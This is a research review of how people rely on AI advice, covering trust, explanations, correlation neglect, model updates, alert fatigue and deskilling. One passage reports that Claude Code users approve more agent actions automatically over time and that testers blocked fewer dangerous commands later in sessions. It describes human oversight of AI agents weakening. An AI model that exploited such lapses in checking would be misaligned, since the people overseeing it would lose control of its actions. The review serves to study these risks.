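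Feedback makes a large difference to how much people rely on AI advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some people got a reliable chatbot, which always argued for the right answer, and others got an unreliable one, which always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

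The questions were hard to work out by reasoning. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. Many real users also have difficulty checking the advice they get. For example, a patient who follows a chatbot's advice and recovers seldom learns whether the advice was right.

There is less evidence about how stakes affect reliance. Small payments made people somewhat less willing to accept wrong answers in the "I don't know" experiments, but in the radiology experiment the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the effect of the AI. We can infer little from either result about how a doctor would use AI advice when their own patient could die. Qazi's doctors worked on fictitious cases, Agarwal's on old records and Chanda's on exam-style questions.

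People can also reject an error only if they can notice it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Chanda and colleagues' results fit this. When CORA contradicted a doctor's right answer, the doctor gave in 2 times out of 25 if they thought none of its citations supported it, and 15 times out of 23 if they thought at least one did. However, the researchers did not assign the citations at random, and doctors whom CORA had already persuaded may have judged its sources more generously.

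### Half wrong in the trial, 5% wrong in use

Researchers often raise the share of wrong advice to get enough mistakes to study. However, the harm measured in a trial where half the advice is wrong does not apply to an advisor that is wrong 5% of the time.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right on 75% of cases, both where the advisor is right and where it is wrong. With advice, the doctor is right 90% of the time when the advice is correct and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The last row of the table shows what could happen if the doctor checked the advice less because it was so rarely wrong.

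| Share of advice that is wrong | Doctor right after wrong advice | Doctor right overall | Right answers lost to wrong advice, per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 12.5 |
| 20% | 50% | 82% | 5 |
| 5% | 50% | 88% | 1.25 |
| 5%, with less checking | 10% | 86% | 3.25 |

When half of the advice is wrong, the doctor does worse with the advisor than alone, so the advisor looks harmful. But a doctor who responds to advice in exactly the same way does 13 points better with the advisor than alone when 5% of the advice is wrong.

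The same adjustment shrinks Qazi's result. If the 18-point difference in first-choice diagnoses came entirely from the three altered cases, each wrong recommendation lowered the chance of a correct diagnosis by about 37 points compared with a correct recommendation. An advisor with a 5% error rate would then lead to about 1.8 more wrong diagnoses per 100 cases than one that never erred.

Even the figure of 1.8 is unreliable, because it is based on the assumption that doctors respond to rare errors as they do to frequent ones. A doctor who catches one mistake in the first three cases may examine the rest closely, while a doctor who has just seen 19 sound recommendations has little reason to. Errors that researchers insert may also be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes by itself. The error rate alone can only set an upper limit. If 5% of the advice is wrong and each mistake affects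 only its own case, the advisor can mislead people on at most five cases in 100. To find out how often it does mislead them, researchers would have to test people with the advisor's real mistakes at their real frequency.

### Do explanations help?

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge AI advice better when they can see the reasons for it. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. An AI gave advice based on the photographs and written specifications together, and it was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw a written explanation, some saw separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, and some saw both the explanation and the separate verdicts.

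| Shown with the overall advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The additions made people follow more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Between the first and last rows, the share of advice that people followed rose by about 10 percentage points when the advice was right and about 8 when it was wrong. Accuracy improved mainly because most of the advice was right, and participants would have reached 75% accuracy by accepting all of it.

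Seeing the two verdicts agree made people more willing to accept the advice, even though the researchers had chosen cars for which agreement did not indicate accuracy. Seeing the verdicts disagree did not affect people's decisions.

The large reviews appear to conflict on whether explanations help. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024, but in 2026 they found that people improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI's advice came with explanations. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were, as happened with the cars. The 2026 finding also comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Explanations offer little protection against bad advice. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual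 explanations did not remove the harm.

### Confidence ratings and pauses

A confidence rating could improve judgement if it were low when the advice was wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 doctors trained in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on benchmarks, and saw a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The score and colour were based on the average rating given by three other language models.

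Doctors in the nudge trial who received these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is useful, but we can't tell from the average score whether they became better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Since half of the advice was wrong, a general warning to rely on it less might also have raised their scores. The traffic light also works only if the other models detect the error. They may miss errors that they would also have made, even if they detect the ones a researcher inserted.

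Showing people an AI's confidence is not enough if they misread it. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw the AI's probabilities and still became less accurate when those probabilities were in the middle of the range. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review found no significant benefit on average from displaying the AI's confidence.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) changed what people saw according to how much they currently trusted the AI. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, 30 problems each, with a simulated AI advisor. After every problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

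The researchers then showed people reasons to accept the advice when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced over-reliance when trust was high but did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

These remedies lower reliance when it is likely to be too high or, in the case of supporting reasons, raise it when it is likely to be too low. This can prevent both kinds of mistake over a series of decisions without making people better at judging a single recommendation. The remedies also depend on asking people about their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour alone, but their methods were not accurate enough.

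### Deciding who should handle each case

Agarwal and colleagues considered changing who makes the decision instead of how the advice looks. They used their results to calculate whether each case should go to a radiologist alone, to the AI alone, or to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Most cases were best left to a radiologist alone or the AI alone. Many more would have gone to radiologists with AI if the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information.

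In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that divided the work between people and AI also had better results, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove the division caused them. A hospital that wants a person to make every decision could still hide the AI's uncertain predictions, since those made the radiologists perform worse.

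## Can a more accurate advisor make final decisions worse?

A more accurate advisor can make final decisions worse in at least two ways. An update may raise the advisor's accuracy but move its mistakes to cases where users have learned to rely on it, and an experiment has demonstrated this harm. People may also count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgement and again in the advice. The claim that a better AI can do harm this way comes from a mathematical model, and its designers found no such harm in the one dataset they applied it to.

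### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate that one flag means a 6.5% chance of disease, and that two flags mean 83.1% if the doctor and the AI used different evidence. But if both reacted to exactly the same evidence, the AI's flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooked this would put the risk at 83% and might order treatment that the patient probably doesn't need.

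Treating overlapping evidence as if it were independent, as the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment did, is called *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues split the effect of advice into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the new information − cost of using the advice badly

The value of the new information is what an ideal decision-maker would gain from the advice, so it can't be negative. Advice therefore does harm only when the loss from misusing it exceeds this value. A more accurate AI doesn't always offer more new information, because its extra accuracy may come from evidence the person already has.

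### How the model works

The same researchers later adapted their model to yes-or-no decisions. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, assume that yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and that the person and the AI each have some clues about the answer. The clues are equally informative, and each can mislead by chance, independently of the others. The model has four ingredients:

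- *Capability* (τ) measures how much evidence someone has, and is proportional to their number of clues. The person's capability is τ_H and the AI's is τ_A.
- *Overlap* (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.
- *Awareness* (α) is how far the person allows for the overlap, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).
- *Trust* (β) is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of the weight it deserves given the overlap they perceive. Kong and colleagues infer it from people's decisions, so it describes reliance rather than belief.

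Each side adds up its clues to get a score, which is positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no. The score points towards the right answer by τ on average and varies around that average with a standard deviation of √(2τ). Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives √(τ/2), and so

standalone accuracy = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. A capability of 0 gives 50% accuracy, 1 gives 76.0% and 2 gives 84.1%.

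A person with advice adds the two scores together after multiplying each by a weight:

weight on own score: w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

weight on the AI's score: w_A = β × τ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

assisted accuracy = Φ( (w_H τ_H + w_A τ_A) / √(2(w_H² τ_H + w_A² τ_A + 2 w_H w_A λ τ_A)) )

The numerator of the last fraction is the signal, and the denominator is the noise. The term containing λ is the extra noise from clues that the two sides share. For someone who ignores the overlap completely (α = 0), the weights are 1 and β.

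### How a better AI can lower accuracy

Suppose a person has 100 clues and a capability of 1, so working alone they are right 76.0% of the time. An AI has ten clues, nine of which the person also has, so λ = 0.9 and its capability is 0.1. The AI alone is right 58.8% of the time. If the person ignores the overlap and gives the advice full weight (β = 1), the signal is 1.1 and the noise is 1.6, so their accuracy falls to 75.4%.

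A better replacement AI has 30 clues, 27 of them shared. It is right 65.1% of the time alone, but the person using it is right only 75.1% of the time.

Chance errors partly cancel out across many clues, but counting some clues twice gives their errors more influence without adding any information, so accuracy falls. The weaker AI adds one new clue and leads the person to count nine others twice, while the stronger one adds three and leads them to count 27 twice. A person who allowed fully for the overlap would lose no accuracy, but would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point from either AI.

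Whether a weak AI does harm depends on whether it increases the noise faster than the signal. If its capability is a small fraction *t* of the person's, it raises the signal by a fraction βt and the noise by about β(β + 2λ)t/2. The noise grows faster when

λ > 1 − β/2

Someone who gives the advice full weight is therefore at risk if they already have more than half of the AI's clues. At half weight (β = 0.5), they are at risk only if they already have more than 75% of them.

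The harm in this example is small. With β = 1, the loss under this formula is never more than about 1.4 percentage points, no matter how accurate the person is alone. The loss can be larger if people give the AI more than full weight.

### When to use the person, the AI or both

The table continues the example with stronger AIs, keeping λ at 0.9 and β at 1.

| AI's capability | AI alone | Person with AI | Most accurate |
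|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 75.4% | Person alone (76.0%) |
| 0.3 | 65.1% | 75.1% | Person alone (76.0%) |
| 0.8 | 73.6% | 76.0% | Person, with or without AI |
| 1.0 | 76.0% | 76.6% | Person with AI |
| 1.1 | 77.1% | 76.9% | AI alone |

For someone who ignores the overlap, advice does harm when the AI's capability is below

τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

which is 0.8 here. If this comes out negative, advice from any AI helps. The AI alone does better than the person with advice when its capability is above

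τ_H × (2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)) / (4βλ)

which is about 1.07 here. The range in which the two do best together is therefore narrow when the overlap is high. With an overlap of 0.3, there is no harmful range, and the person with advice does better than the AI until the AI is right about 86% of the time.

Giving the advice less weight can help people who don't notice the overlap. With the AI of capability 0.3, cutting β from 1 to 0.5 raises the person's accuracy from 75.1% to 75.8%, and cutting it to 0.2 raises it to 76.1%, slightly better than working alone. But when the overlap is low, people who give the advice less weight benefit less from it. With an overlap of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, the AI alone becomes more accurate than the person with advice once it is right 79% of the time, instead of 86%. A campaign to make staff trust an AI more could therefore improve decisions in a department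 where the overlap is low and worsen them in one where it is high and unnoticed.

Kong and colleagues conclude that a hospital or company should hide a weak AI's advice, show a stronger AI's advice, and eventually let the AI decide alone. They also recommend training AIs to find what people miss. A more capable AI doesn't necessarily have a smaller share of clues that the person already knows. If it picks up clues at random from a fixed pool, that share is expected to equal the share of the pool the person knows, however many clues the AI has.

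The case for letting the AI decide alone depends on people continuing to misuse its advice, because in the model, someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as the AI. The exact boundaries also depend on how the model scores mistakes. The earlier version by Amin and colleagues, which covers numerical estimates scored by squared error, has the same tipping point of one-half for people who give full weight to the advice. But in that version, once the overlap passes a certain level, the person with advice is never the best choice, whatever the AI's capability. In the yes-or-no version with equal starting odds, that happens only when the overlap is complete.

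### The ChatBench reanalysis

Kong and colleagues applied the model to the ChatBench data on GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. They used 2,199 cases in which someone answered alone first and the AI then recommended a definite option. People's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI's recommendations that were right | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| People's final answers that were right | 85.1% | 79.5% |

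People using GPT-4o did worse than if they had always accepted its recommendation. With Llama-3.1-8b, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The more accurate AI still led to more accurate final answers, so these data don't show a better advisor making decisions worse. The 21-point gain is probably higher than the gain across all conversations, because the analysis left out 685 cases in which the AI gave no definite answer.

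The estimate of β was 0.285, which means that people gave the AI's evidence just over a quarter of the ideal weight. They still followed GPT-4o 70% of the time when it disagreed with their first answer. The weight measures how strongly their decisions responded to the AI's reliability on each question, not how often they followed its advice. Kong and colleagues calculated that reliability from up to 50 attempts by the model, but participants saw only one conversation and could not know it. Some of the apparent distrust may therefore be reasonable uncertainty about whether the AI was right.

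The estimate is also imprecise because Kong and colleagues had to cap the strength of the AI's evidence. In about 62% of the cases, the AI was either always right or always wrong across its attempts, which would make its evidence infinitely strong. Different caps gave values of β between 0.22 and 0.37, all well below 1, so the finding that people gave the AI too little weight by this standard doesn't depend on the cap.

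To estimate the effect of better-judged reliance, the researchers simulated a rule for when the person and the AI disagreed. The rule chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the person's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, it followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama-3.1-8b, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. Kong and colleagues suggest that participants did better than the rule with Llama, the weaker model, because they could read its reasoning and spot its mistakes.

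The data are much less informative about whether people neglected the overlap. One method estimated awareness at 0.32 and another at 1, which would mean no neglect. Their estimates of the overlap also differed. The method that Kong and colleagues prefer gave 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8b, while the other gave 0.48 and 0.37, which reverses the order of the models. Both estimates of awareness were positive, whereas the boundaries above assume no awareness.

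None of these estimates is close to the harmful region. With a β of 0.285, even someone who completely ignored the overlap would be harmed only if the overlap exceeded 0.86. The highest estimate for any subject was 0.25, for Llama-3.1-8b on mathematics. A better test would use a task where the person and the AI work from the same evidence, such as reading an X-ray. It would also need to measure the overlap precisely and include an AI weak enough for the model to predict harm. The model fits these multiple-choice questions poorly because it assumes two possible answers and the questions had four.

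### When an update moves the mistakes

A more accurate advisor can also cause harm without any double counting, if it makes mistakes on cases the old one got right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that its advice on elderly patients is safe to follow. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these new mistakes and follows some of the wrong advice.

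Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether boxes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the answer computed perfectly, for no gain or loss. Someone who accepted every recommendation would break even on average. To make money, workers had to learn which boxes Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

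Suppose a worker has learned the pattern and accepts Marvin's answer on 80 boxes out of 100, earning $3.20 and getting all 100 final decisions right. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but all 15 of its mistakes are now on boxes where the worker has learned to accept its answer. If the worker doesn't change when they accept Marvin's answer, they earn only 20 cents, and the assisted accuracy falls from 100% to 85%.

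In the experiment, the update came after 75 of the 150 rounds. Workers did better if the new version made no new kinds of mistake, but if it made new kinds, they earned less than workers whose AI had not been updated. Their results settled again as they learned the new pattern of mistakes. Learning it was easier than it would be in most jobs because they found out after every box whether they had been right. The size of the loss also depends on the payment rule, under which accepting a wrong recommendation cost four times what accepting a right one earned.

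Bansal and colleagues proposed a *compatibility score* to measure this risk before an update:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

They calculated compatibility scores for models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, comparing older versions trained on 200 examples with newer versions trained on 5,000. The newer versions ranked people better every time, but their compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76, meaning they got wrong 24% to 60% of the cases that the older versions had got right. Most real updates start from a better model than one trained on 200 examples, so they may introduce fewer new mistakes. Developers can also penalise new mistakes during training, which in these tests could often improve compatibility somewhat with little loss of performance.

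The score counts all new mistakes equally, but they matter most where users have stopped checking. An update that introduces mistakes in a random 2% of cases may do less harm than one that introduces them in 1%, if those cases all involve elderly patients whose results the doctor no longer questions.

### Evidence since 2025

Recent studies confirm that updates to language models still introduce new mistakes. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) compared older and newer versions of several small models with downloadable weights. On one set of programming problems, the older versions solved 43 to 125 problems, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those. Sheng and Lu also tested warning signs that might predict such failures, such as the new model's low confidence, but none worked best for every task and update. In *The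 Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite judged the relevance of search results better overall than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

Users may not notice when an advisor changes. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) describes a case from September 2026, when the French company Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new version of its chatbot. The main visible change was a renamed option, but the chatbot's judgements became more cautious and moved 40% closer to the average of four other chatbots. These were political judgements with no agreed right answer, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. But someone who had learned when to rely on the old version would have had little reason to start checking again.

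None of these studies measured how updates affected people's decisions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) still relies on Bansal's 2019 experiment for the claim that updates can make people working with AI perform worse. Hatherley adds that hospitals may update their copies of a system separately, so a doctor who works at two hospitals could get different advice about identical patients. No known experiment since 2025 has repeated Bansal's test with a current language model.

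In the closest recent study, *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people can recognise a bad update. They had 280 people correct a software agent's moves in a simple computer game. After each round of corrections, most participants watched the old and new versions play and chose which to keep, having been told that an update could make the agent worse. When it did, people who watched both versions play the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw a board on which the versions differed most chose correctly 73% of the time.

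A hospital could use the same idea by showing staff the cases where a new version's advice differs from the old one's, especially those where only the new version is wrong. It would need to test this first, because the participants were not professionals and were judging a game agent rather than medical advice.

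## How does reliance change with experience?

People who use an advisor at work for months usually get less feedback than the workers in Bansal's game. They may still learn when to follow it, but they may also stop checking its answers, dismiss its alerts or lose some of their own skill. A single-session experiment mostly shows how people treat an advisor that is new to them.

### Learning how accurate an advisor is

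Many people now use the same chatbot for several unrelated tasks, and it may be good at one and poor at another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people's opinion of such an assistant develops. They had 240 US adults answer ten questions in each of three tasks, in varying order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day trip and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions.

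On each question, participants either gave their own answer or let the AI answer. Either way, they then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence justified.

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task into the next. A participant who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher than another's tended to start the next task 3 to 4 points higher. Once the researchers controlled for that estimate, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference. Someone who first used the assistant for grammar would therefore expect less of its travel plans than someone who first used it for pictures.

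Biswas and colleagues treat this as a failure of reasoning, because an ideal user would start each task afresh. That standard may be too strict, since the same system did all three tasks and its poor grammar could reasonably count as weak evidence about its travel plans. Some of the carry-over may also come from people who give high ratings to everything. It was 4.3 points in a simple analysis and 3.0 in one that allowed for such differences between people.

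People's odds of letting the AI answer were about 21% higher when their estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher, and about 14% lower when their confidence in their own ability was 10 points higher. Biswas and colleagues conclude that people's reliance on AI depends mainly on how accurate they believe it is, and less on how accurate it actually is. By these figures, self-confidence matters not much less than beliefs about the AI's accuracy.

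### A model of trust that changes after each case

To judge how far people's estimates should have moved, Biswas and colleagues used a standard model of learning called the Beta–Binomial model. It treats a person's initial opinion as if it came from a number of earlier cases. If the initial estimate is *b*, the number of imagined cases is *S*, and the advisor then gets *k* of *n* real cases right,

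ideal estimate = (*S* × *b* + *k*) / (*S* + *n*)

The researchers calculated *S* by asking people how accurate they would think the AI was if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 70% and would move to 72.7% after a right answer or 63.6% after a wrong one has an *S* of 10, which means ten real cases would count as much as their initial opinion.

Suppose this person sees the AI get three of ten grammar questions right. The ideal estimate is then (7 + 3)/20, or 50%. If the person makes only half of the ideal change, their estimate is still 60%, twice the AI's true accuracy. After the AI gets nine of ten picture questions right, the ideal estimate is 80%, but this person's is 75%. Slow learners therefore overestimate bad advisors and underestimate good ones.

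People may learn somewhat faster than the experiment suggests. If they answered the two hypothetical questions carelessly, the ideal changes would be inaccurate, which would tend to make the real changes look too small in comparison. Ten questions per task are also too few to show whether people eventually catch up.

### Errors and first impressions

Trust can recover slowly after an error even if people reason perfectly. In the model, a person who estimated the advisor's accuracy at *b* before the error needs to see *b*/(1 − *b*) right answers in a row, rounded up, to return to that estimate. This number rises with *b* because an error is more informative when it is less expected. It takes three right answers if the person thought the advisor was 70% accurate, nine at 90%, and 49 at 98%.

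Some people react more strongly than this. *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024) cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which forecasters gave too much weight to an algorithm's errors and tended to choose a less accurate human instead. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the slow learning in the later Delft study, which is an average over many successes and failures. People could overreact to some errors while learning slowly overall.

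Whether early errors do more damage than late ones is less clear. If the ideal learner's estimate starts at 70%, an error on the first case lowers it by 6.4 points. If the estimate is still 70% before the twentieth case, an error on that case lowers it by only 2.3 points. But the order of the errors doesn't affect the learner's final estimate. Erlei and colleagues cite three studies in which people reacted more strongly to early errors, while Biswas and colleagues cite one in which people often gave the most weight to the latest result.

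An early error could also have a lasting effect if it leads people to stop consulting the advisor. A doctor who stops after two bad answers won't see later good ones that could correct the first impression. This couldn't happen in the 2026 experiment, because participants saw the AI's answer to every question.

When an AI makes errors on one task, people can come to use it less or more on another. In an experiment by Erlei and colleagues, 611 people played farmers who predicted how much water two invented crops needed. Participants received a simple rule for the easy crop and had to work out the hard one from experience. They could delegate either prediction to an AI. When the AI made systematic errors on the hard crop, people used it less for the easy one, although it was still the best available predictor there. When it made systematic errors on the easy crop, people sometimes used it more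 for the hard one. Improving an assistant on one task could therefore change how much people rely on it for another, in a direction that is hard to predict.

### Alerts that people stop reading

Hospital software warns doctors and nurses about dangerous drug combinations, allergies and doses. Staff often describe *alert fatigue*, in which they pay less attention to warnings as they receive more of them. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they had read the alerts at first, and some alerts had made them anxious. Later they would recognise an alert and dismiss it without reading which drugs it named. One said "you just click through them automatically". Some broke the habit after changing roles or making a mistake.

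The numerical evidence mostly compares people who get many alerts with people who get few, rather than following the same people over time. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of UK hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them, and reported a greater loss of vigilance, than nurses who received fewer than 10. Busy wards probably produce more alerts and also tire nurses more, so the alerts may not be the whole cause.

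*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff at different health systems overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. The same review describes an academic medical centre that averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were clinically insignificant. A perfectly attentive doctor there would have overridden about 44 of the 48. A doctor who dismissed all 48 unread would have missed about four clinically significant alerts, but their override rate would have been only 8 percentage points higher.

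The override rate therefore can't show whether staff have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that an override may be a response to a duplicate message or a justified clinical decision. A hospital would learn more by checking whether staff override more of the important alerts as they gain experience. It could also remove useless alerts. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission cut them by 75%, and staff became more willing to accept the rest.

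### Approving more and checking less

Some of the best records of long-term use come from Claude Code, a coding agent. When Anthropic published an analysis of its logs in February 2026, the agent still asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full automatic approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users did so in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, according to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*. But the rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% after about ten sessions to around 9%.

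These figures suggest that many users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. But as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains, part of the change may just be users adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product. The agent also improved during the period, and people who disliked it probably stopped using it before they reached 750 sessions.

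Users can be right to check less as they gain experience. Suppose it takes one minute to check a command and 30 minutes to repair an uncaught mistake. If checking always finds the mistake, it saves time only when more than one command in 30 is wrong. A new user who expects mistakes in 10% of commands should therefore check them all, but should stop doing so after learning that the rate is 1%. A command that could delete a customer database is still worth checking, because a mistake would do far more damage.

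There is some evidence that users review an agent's plans more closely than its individual actions. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of individual actions but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People who know more about the subject also delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from experts and five per instruction from novices. Experts were also about twice as likely to finish with verifiable success, such as passing tests. However, Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert. The analysis also measured users' knowledge of the subject rather than their time spent with the tool.

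An approval rate has the same weakness as an override rate, because it combines good and bad requests. To separate learning from complacency, researchers need to know how often people approve the bad ones. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Doing worse after more practice looks like complacency, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people check badly.

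### What happens when the AI is taken away

Reliance can also change how well people do without the advisor. Researchers call a loss of unassisted skill *deskilling*. The cleanest evidence comes from short randomised experiments. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some could ask GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and others worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

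In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% in the control group. This comparison was unfair because the researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could meet that threshold by copying its answers. The researchers excluded 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students probably remained in the AI group.

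The second experiment fixed this by testing all participants on easy problems beforehand. Among the 585 people who remained, AI users solved 71% of the final problems and the control group solved 77%. AI users skipped 10% and the control group 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. These two experiments therefore give stronger evidence for a loss of accuracy than for a loss of persistence, though Liu and colleagues report the same pattern in a third, on reading comprehension. Participants' pay didn't depend on right answers, so they lost no money by skipping.

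The harm was greatest among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start. But the groups had scored about equally on the earlier test, which makes it more plausible that copying answers caused some of the harm.

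The control group had just practised 11 problems, and many of the AI users hadn't. Fifteen minutes of copying probably doesn't destroy a skill, but lost practice can add up in a school. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the trial's control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed as a tutor reduced this harm.

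### Deskilling among doctors

Doctors who have practised for decades have more skill to lose than newer doctors, and less to learn. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that, in late 2021, introduced an AI system for spotting growths and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

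| Period | AI | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and focused without it.

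The clinics also became busier at the same time, with the total number of examinations rising from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani argues that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time per patient. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may only have changed their habits. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find.

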